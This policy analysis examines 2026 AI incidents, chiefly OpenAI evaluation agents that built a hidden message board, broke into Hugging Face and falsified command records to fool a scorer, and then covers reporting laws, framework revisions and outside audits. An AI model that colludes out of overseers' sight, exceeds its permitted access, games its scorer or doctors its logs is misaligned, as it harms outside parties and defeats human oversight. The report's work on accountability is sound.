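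The July attack on Hugging Face shows that ordinary logs can be inadequate for attributing an incident. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the attack that many research workloads shared one credential for an internal software repository, so the credential alone couldn't identify the agent using it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the transcripts had no times for individual actions and that most were missing some activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one command. Logs used for attribution therefore have to be stored where agents can't alter them.

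Even so, the investigators estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They based this estimate on a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged, searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. About 95% of the agents involved were running an unreleased research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers could also have agents identify themselves to each website with a cryptographic signature that an impostor couldn't copy, so that the site owner would know which company to contact. But an agent that finds an unapproved way onto the internet may well not sign its requests, so the developer's own log of connections matters more. Neither measure helps much with downloaded models, because no developer sees what they do.

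### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI gave its explanation on 26 August 2026, in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside account is a joint investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. Redwood Research published it too, but the two copies are not separate confirmations.

The two accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in the internal software repository. METR counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

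The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to get. OpenAI describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR found that many agents already had the hidden string, or could work it out, within hours of setting up the message board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI also describes this mistaken belief, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would stop an agent that is looking for them but would do little about one that already has the answer and is trying to disguise how it got it.

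Hugging Face's investigators interpreted the incident more mildly. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. This is compatible with METR's account, since an agent pursuing a test score can do serious damage even if damage is not its goal.

OpenAI and METR both blame the incident on impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the specified way. If that is right, OpenAI's models had probably "solved" some impossible tasks by other means, which OpenAI's version of the scorer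 didn't check for.

The outside report is more informative about how many agents went along with the attack. OpenAI quotes agents that refused and calls this a sign that some ethical boundaries remained active, but it doesn't say how common refusal was. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

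OpenAI is almost the only source on containment, because METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards. OpenAI says it had left off protections it uses in its public products, and that the monitors reading models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of such compromises more than 100-fold. But "could" suggests that this figure is a best case, and OpenAI gives no counts.

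OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour's origin is more tentative. Probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began because the models generalised from training in which they were allowed to cooperate. This is plausible, but the company does not report retraining the models without that material to test it, and METR's investigation did not cover the question.

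### The missed warnings

The outside report covers the warnings only briefly, so the fullest account of them comes from OpenAI, which missed the warnings at the time. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and its improvised message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. After the repository failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 July, and OpenAI noticed on 19 July.

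OpenAI's blog post gives a 16-step timeline that omits the 27 June alert. The post says the leaders responding on 5 July did not appreciate the message board's existence or significance. This can be true even though responders knew about the board a week earlier, since the knowledge may not have reached those leaders. But someone who read only the blog post would probably conclude that the company had overlooked a faint signal, when its staff had identified the problem and decided to let the run continue.

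Critics can also oversimplify. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company let evaluations continue after both alerts. It did so after the 27 June alert, but in July it interrupted them, although its repairs were inadequate. The office also accused agents of altering records to avoid detection, whereas METR found that in the cases it saw, the agents were reasoning about how to fool the automated scorer, not people.

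### Weak controls and fast-growing capability

OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that its incidents happened because its security controls weren't good enough to catch this behaviour and because its models improved faster than the company had predicted. Many security experts put more weight on the controls, arguing that basic ones would have prevented many of these incidents.

OpenAI's evidence on Hugging Face gives the experts considerable support. The shared credential and the unmonitored evaluations were ordinary weaknesses that the company could have fixed. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the repository software. A basic security checklist can't remove unknown flaws, but it can limit how far an intruder gets after exploiting one.

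The shares of the incident attributed to the two causes also need not add up to 100%. If the attack needed both weak controls and a very capable model, removing either would have prevented it, so the whole incident can be attributed to each.

Faster progress than expected is a better excuse for the first failure than for later ones. OpenAI may not have foreseen in early May that isolated agents would start writing to each other, but by 27 June its responders had seen it happen.

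### When an outside tester runs the model

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had trained the model, set up the environment and run the test, so nobody else could share much of the blame. Blame is harder to assign when another organisation runs the test. In July, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI about an exercise in which a model attacked a real website.

| Incident | What the agents were told | Actual internet access | What happened |
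|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test | They had no internet access | Open, because of a configuration mistake | A model broke into a real site whose name matched the fictional target |
| AISI's test | Which networks they could and couldn't attack, but not how they could use the internet | Open, by design | Sol used real outside accounts and services that it didn't need for the task |
| OpenAI's test | To use only the specified weakness | Agents got round the controls | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

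In Irregular's test, the model did roughly what it was told to do, but to a real target that it mistook for part of the simulation. The tester's mistake explains most of what went wrong, and basic checks of the network connection and the domain name would probably have prevented it. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, which also suggests that the environment was at fault. A configuration mistake also led to the four Claude cases that Anthropic investigated. A more careful model might have noticed that the target was real, so the developer's training is a smaller part of the explanation.

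AISI's test is less clear-cut, because both AISI and the developer had something to fix. AISI said the missing guidance on internet use may have contributed, and it had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. But no sensible reading of the task required Sol to try to get round a real service's account-recovery process, and that tendency comes from the developer's training.

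A developer that gives its model to a tester keeps some of the responsibility for what happens. It knows better than the tester how the model tends to behave, and it usually has a say in which safeguards are removed. OpenAI responded to these incidents by promising to review how it agrees the scope of tests, assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring. A developer can do all of these before a test starts. The tester has to build the environment as agreed, check that it works and monitor the test for problems. AISI detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour of detecting it.

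Similar reasoning applies to a deployer, the organisation that puts a model into use. A business that gives an agent its passwords and vague instructions has a duty to limit what the agent can access. The business bears less of the blame if the developer knew that the model tended to exceed its instructions and didn't warn customers.

Blame for an incident need not add up to 100%. If the developer and the tester each skipped a check that would have prevented the incident, each is fully at fault for its own omission, and the other's omission is no defence. Companies argue about shares partly because the shares of any compensation do have to total 100%.

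The owners of affected sites usually bear the least responsibility. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other wikis that the agents used, told Satter and Seetharaman that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind" the machine. He also said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

### What an incident report needs

A reader can't divide blame without knowing what each party knew and controlled. A useful report would contain at least the following:

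- **For provenance:** the model and version, who ran it, on what task, and how investigators linked it to the act.
- **For cause:** the agent's instructions, the access it was meant to have and the access it had, the safeguards that were off, and any tests of what would have happened with them on.
- **For responsibility:** who agreed to those settings, who was supposed to check them, and every earlier warning, with its date, who saw it and what they decided.

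OpenAI's August post on the outside tests covers the instructions, the access and the dates reasonably well. It doesn't name the model in Irregular's test or state whether OpenAI had inspected either environment beforehand. The second omission makes it hard to judge OpenAI's part in the incident.

Reports also need a date and a list of corrections, because early accounts are often incomplete. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

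### Who writes the first account

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its agents as the attackers. Hugging Face could describe the damage from its own records, but only OpenAI's records contained the agents' instructions, their reasoning and the earlier alerts. The first full account of the cause therefore came from OpenAI, which had the most to lose from it.

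Such a company can produce a favourable account without lying, by choosing which period and which questions to investigate. OpenAI set METR's period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI also requested a question on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes, but it was also the question most likely to place part of the cause outside the company.

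OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from redactions marked in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read transcripts too long for people to get through. It acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by its own analysis agents.

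METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend for continued access on the companies they investigate. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested.

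The investigators describe OpenAI as forthcoming. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and replaced a selected set of about 285 transcripts with a much fuller one, which led them to revise their report significantly. Shutting the developer out of an investigation would also be foolish, since its staff understand the systems best.

A reader can still weigh a developer's account by asking which parts go against the developer's interest. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that its staff let the run continue on 27 June, so that admission is quite credible. The claim that its current monitoring would have caught the attack more than a day in advance may be just as true, but it makes the company look good, and nobody outside the company has reported checking it. GovAI's brief recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which would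 let someone other than the developer choose the dates and questions.

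## Legal reporting duties and independent checks

Governments have begun to limit developers' control over what they disclose about their own systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish certain documents and report certain incidents to a state office. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets similar duties. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets binding requirements in the EU's AI Act.

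### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws, and the others copy much of it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois' SB 315 as closely following the definitions and thresholds in SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
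|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| What they report | Safety framework, transparency report for each model, summaries of risk from internal use, critical safety incidents | Safety framework, report on each model, serious incidents | As in California | As in California, plus an annual independent audit |
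| To whom | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | The EU's AI Office; also national authorities for incidents | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
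| What the public sees | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions; yearly anonymised incident data | Summaries of the framework and model reports where needed; no incident reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | August 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so a developer that already publishes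 full cards may have little new to write.

Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

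*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so someone harmed by a model can't sue under it. Illinois also adopted the 72-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

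OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face breach on 19 July. If every regime had been in force and the breach had been reportable under each, reports would have been due by 22 July in New York and Illinois, by 24 July in the EU, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and by 3 August in California. The Californian and European periods start when the developer finds out, so a developer with slow monitoring gets extra time, and the eight days OpenAI took to notice the breach would not have counted.

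A company can use one document to meet requirements in several jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its safety framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in the EU. This saves work, but readers should still check the document against the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, whereas OpenAI's paraphrase mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities". The rest of OpenAI's definition is broad enough to include injuries, but someone who reads only OpenAI's document might not realise that the law counts serious injuries too.

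### Descriptions and measurements

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any safety metrics. The numbers it contains, such as 10²⁶ operations and 50 people, only determine which developers and risks the law covers. A large developer has to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer sets the thresholds itself and can express them in words. It also has to summarise the results of its risk assessments, but the law doesn't specify whether that means a table of scores with run counts or one sentence stating that the risk is low. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same template.

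The EU Code comes closer to requiring measurement. For each kind of systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what models can do. OpenAI's framework shows how much latitude that leaves. In its middle tier for loss of control, a model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Someone could test for that, but OpenAI doesn't say what rate counts as reliable or list the methods. It describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, and has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

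A law can require a developer to publish a figure without setting a limit on it. There is a decent argument for leaving metrics out of a statute, because the known ones are poor, legislatures amend laws slowly, and a number in a law quickly becomes a pass mark. But California could still ask each large developer for its number of agent runs, the share it monitored, and the number of incidents it detected at each severity level. Developers would still manage risk as they see fit, and the state could begin to calculate incident rates.

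California will soon publish aggregated data on critical safety incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised report on those it has reviewed, and the office's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. Very few companies train models this large, so it may be hard to describe an incident in much detail without revealing which company it involved. The total could also be zero, which would be weak evidence of safety because a critical safety incident is defined so narrowly.

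### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI notes in its September brief. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
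- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third require someone to be hurt. The second requires harm that meets the definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If about 700 agents break into another company's systems but nobody is injured and losses stay below $1 billion, the incident doesn't qualify under any of these.

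Only the fourth kind could plausibly have applied. OpenAI designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. Some agents falsified records, but apparently only to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls" and whether the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI doesn't give the officials' reasoning, so it isn't clear on which of these points the case failed.

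OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The European rules fit the event much better because they treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category, which doesn't require anyone to be injured. They still don't cover behaviour that causes neither a breach nor measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the agents' takeover of the German wiki doesn't clearly fit any category, even though OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The EU reports go only to the AI Office and national authorities, so the public wouldn't have learned of either event from them.

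New York and Illinois borrowed California's definitions, so if the Hugging Face attack happened again in 2027, it would probably fall below their thresholds too, and the shorter deadline would not apply.

The developer is also the first to decide whether to report an incident. Under OpenAI's framework, its staff analyse each incident to determine whether it meets the legal criteria. A regulator can't review that decision if it never hears about the incident. SB 53 partly remedies this by letting the public file reports, so the researchers who found the wiki posts could have sent their report to the state. But outsiders will seldom see incidents that happen only inside a company, so the state depends on employees willing to report them.

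Even when an incident must be reported, the report can contain little information. The California reporting form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items. Neither list includes the model version, the agent's instructions, which safeguards were off or any earlier warnings. The developer may add to its report later but doesn't have to. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the state laws for not specifying what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

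### Proposals for wider duties

The recommendations in GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, would close much of this gap. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The two changes depend on each other, because SB 53 already covers internal use in principle, as its reporting form shows, but failures inside a company rarely kill anyone, so the injury requirement excludes nearly all of them. Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including near misses. The developer would then have to submit a plan to fix what failed, someone would check that it had done so, and other developers would learn the lessons. The EU rules currently require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons.

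In November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom also recommended wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their other, much broader proposals include giving the state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

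Near misses are hard to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as a near miss any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. It states that this working definition may not be usable as it stands, and that experts had reached no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. The difficulty is in deciding which events "could have" caused harm. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong temporary file could have deleted a hospital's records if it had been working in another directory.

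A loose definition would burden the regulator as well as the developer. Given the tens of thousands of problematic cases reported in September, 20,000 a year might meet it. If each took an official two hours to assess, the regulator would need about 20 full-time staff, who would mostly read about harmless test runs and could easily miss the serious cases. A narrower rule might require an individual report only when a model gains unauthorised access to a real outside system, or when it disables a control and staff don't notice within a set time. Developers could report everything else as totals, along with the number of runs.

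Another drawback is that people write less candidly when their words may be used against them. Falling below the reporting threshold did not protect OpenAI from California's lawsuit in November. Kara proposes trialling a safe harbour, which would give a company some legal protection if it reports early and openly. Aviation in the United States has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

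A safe harbour for AI developers would need similar limits. If it covered compensation as well as fines, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses because OpenAI reported the incident. If it covered events the developer had been warned about, it would reward companies for ignoring warnings and reporting afterwards. The easiest version to defend would waive regulatory penalties for promptly reported near misses without limiting victims' claims. Even that might not persuade companies to report, since their lawyers may worry more about private lawsuits than fines.

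AI Central's opinion newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that wider duties favour the largest companies, which already have lawyers and compliance teams and can absorb the cost, while developers of open-weight models may struggle. It also argues that the remedies proposed in September, mostly audits and duties of care, do not address sandbox design, which was the actual weakness. The first objection applies less to SB 53 than to some other proposals, because most of SB 53's duties start at $500 million in revenue. The second is a fair criticism of reporting on its own, but it applies less to Kara's package, which would require a developer to fix the sandbox and prove it had done so.

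### Carnegie's "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper presents SB 53 as mainly a way to get evidence. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do, and government bodies then check their claims.

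Singer and colleagues think the early choices in implementing SB 53 will shape how California manages these risks for years. They single out which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also identify needs that SB 53 leaves unmet: more people who can evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

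SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a developer could fully meet the second requirement by reporting that it involved none. The ban on misleading statements helps only if someone discovers that a statement is misleading. Singer and colleagues are right that a first law can be worth having for the evidence it produces, but that argument is harder to make when the best-known failure of SB 53's first year fell outside its reporting duty.

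There are also few people who can do the verifying. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the California office that receives the incident reports.

### Changes that developers don't announce

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the developer can change what the law requires of it by rewriting the framework. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to list the changes.

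*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would miss by relying on developers' own accounts of their revisions. Twelve developers published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and the study collected every public version of those frameworks it could find. It then tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result.

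Each material change falls into one of three groups. It is announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without the direction or substance. "We have updated our evaluation procedures" would be an example. Otherwise it is silent. Zhu defines a strict and a lenient rate:

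strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a revision makes 20 material changes, and the developer announces 7, partly announces 7 and omits 6. The strict rate counts the partly announced changes as omitted and is 13 out of 20, or 65%, while the lenient rate counts only the 6 omitted changes and is 30%.

The results were close to that. Under the strict standard, 64% of material changes were silent (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%), and under the lenient one, 30% were. Developers had therefore mentioned about a third of all changes too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

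That difference doesn't necessarily mean that developers hide bad news. Zhu considers whether people who write changelogs record the changes they intended and overlook the rest, but points out that this alone wouldn't make weakenings less visible than strengthenings. It might if additions are easier to notice. People are usually proud of a new commitment and give it its own paragraph, whereas a deleted clause leaves no text to notice. The data are consistent with both this explanation and concealment.

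The study has several other limits, most of which Zhu reports openly.

- **Coding by a language model.** A system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 produced one change. Three repeat runs by the same model agreed well with each other, but the same model may make the same mistake three times. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and some of the documents were Anthropic's own.
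- **A sensitive lenient rate.** Zhu changed 56 judgments about how far a developer had announced a change, 46 of them from silent to partly announced. Those 46 leave the strict rate as it was. The width of the confidence interval implies roughly 350 material changes, so they probably lowered the lenient rate by more than 10 percentage points.
- **Counting rules.** Splitting one commitment into three can raise the silent rate. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. Dropping one item from a list counts as much as dropping a promise to halt development.
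- **Clustering.** Changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement, so they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than 59 to 69%.

The 75% is thus a count of edits, and it doesn't show that frameworks are weaker overall, let alone three-quarters weaker. The strict silent rate is more reliable, since only a great many coding errors could bring 64% down to a level most readers would consider good disclosure.

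Developers can show every change to a safety policy with little effort by publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes. Someone who read only the version history and changelog would have missed two of them under the strict standard. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, so Zhu would also require developers to list the material changes.

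Some revision records are much worse. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including the one that removed its numerical limits. Across the twelve developers, Zhu found nine cases where a company had changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label, so two people citing the same version of a framework could be quoting different promises. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog for four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

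### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Checking a risk report, unlike comparing published frameworks, requires access to evidence inside the company. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to non-public material to review one section of a risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains unusually clearly how the review worked, so it is a good case for judging what an outside check can add.

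In its section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

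METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of abilities "we don't expect to see".

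Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

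During the review, METR also learned through correspondence that one of the five participants had never directly answered whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic had written that none of them believed it did. METR called that statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Readers could not have discovered this from the published report.

METR also disputed Anthropic's argument itself. It objected that Anthropic treated AI research as the field in which dangerous automation would appear first, but did not explicitly argue for this. METR also held that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because partial automation could speed up AI progress enormously too.

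METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. Of the five main claims it assessed, METR agreed with four and was uncertain about one, and it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three. Its agreement rested substantially on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but much of it only became available after release, so it can't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for releasing the model when it did.

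Readers still have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. It also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. None of this material is public. METR says Anthropic's published summaries of the survey and the monitoring are generally consistent with what it saw, but much of what it saw was also summarized by Anthropic. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence private.

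Anthropic could also have stopped publication. It had a confidentiality agreement with METR and, because the process was still a trial, a general right of veto as well as the right to redact. It redacted nothing. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. Still, a veto makes it harder to know how many harsher reviews of other companies never came out. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future.

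METR began the official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Anthropic invited METR's review voluntarily. Illinois has gone furthest towards making such checks compulsory. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits and describes the law as the first in the United States to require them.

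A compliance audit is narrower than what METR did. An auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require. If the framework requires a staff survey about a model's abilities, and the company surveys 16 employees, it may well pass. METR's most serious criticisms concerned whether the survey supported the conclusion. An auditor could also raise this if the state interprets the duty broadly, but a company that wants to pass has an incentive to write a framework that is easy to follow.

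In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. Random Lengths News reports that he has ordered state agencies to fast-track both. A registry helps a developer or regulator find a qualified auditor, but doesn't oblige a frontier developer to hire one. If adopted, the experts' November recommendations would add that obligation, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

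Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer, presumably with continuing access to its staff and systems, rather than reviewing a finished report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to having them, AI Central reports. An embedded evaluator could object to a survey's wording before anyone answers, which would have been far more useful to Anthropic than a review in April. But evaluators with access to a company's data and staff may still be restricted in what they can publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show.

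Federal law could still change these requirements. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that combines independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power with preemption of state law in three specific functions. If Congress passed it and those functions included auditing, the Illinois audits might never take place. Otherwise, auditors in 2028 will have to establish which version of each framework applied on which date, and for some developers the version number may not be enough to do so.

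## How regulators, investors, customers and researchers use the reports

An accurate report reduces risk only if someone makes a better decision because of it. Readers of these reports face different decisions, so no single figure would serve them all.

| Reader | Decision | Figures that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether to investigate, restrict a model or write a rule | Capability without safeguards; incidents by severity, with exposure and detection rate |
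| Investors | Whether to buy shares at a given price | What past incidents cost, including paused training and delayed releases |
| Insurers | Whether to cover losses, and at what premium | Claims and incident rates by type of use; the chance that one fault hits many customers at once |
| Customers | Which model to use and what access to give it | Rate of unauthorised actions on similar work, with the product's normal safeguards on |
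| Researchers | Which claims to check and which failures to study | Test methods, raw counts and detailed incident descriptions |

Developers seldom publish safety metrics in a form that suits the decisions regulators, investors, customers and researchers have to make, and evidence that anyone uses the metrics is patchy. In the best-documented cases from 2026, people used descriptions of particular incidents rather than failure rates.

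### Regulators and legislators

The clearest examples of lawmakers using the reports are the letters that Representative Casar's and Senator Blumenthal's offices sent OpenAI after the August reports on the Hugging Face attack. Casar's complaint depended on the dates of internal alerts, which only OpenAI could have supplied. A letter from a member of Congress doesn't compel an answer, though it can lead to a hearing or a subpoena.

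In November, California's lawsuit against OpenAI cited 80 incidents, and Governor Newsom's expert advisers recommended wider incident reporting. The advice may become law, but so far no published safety metric has clearly led to a binding rule.

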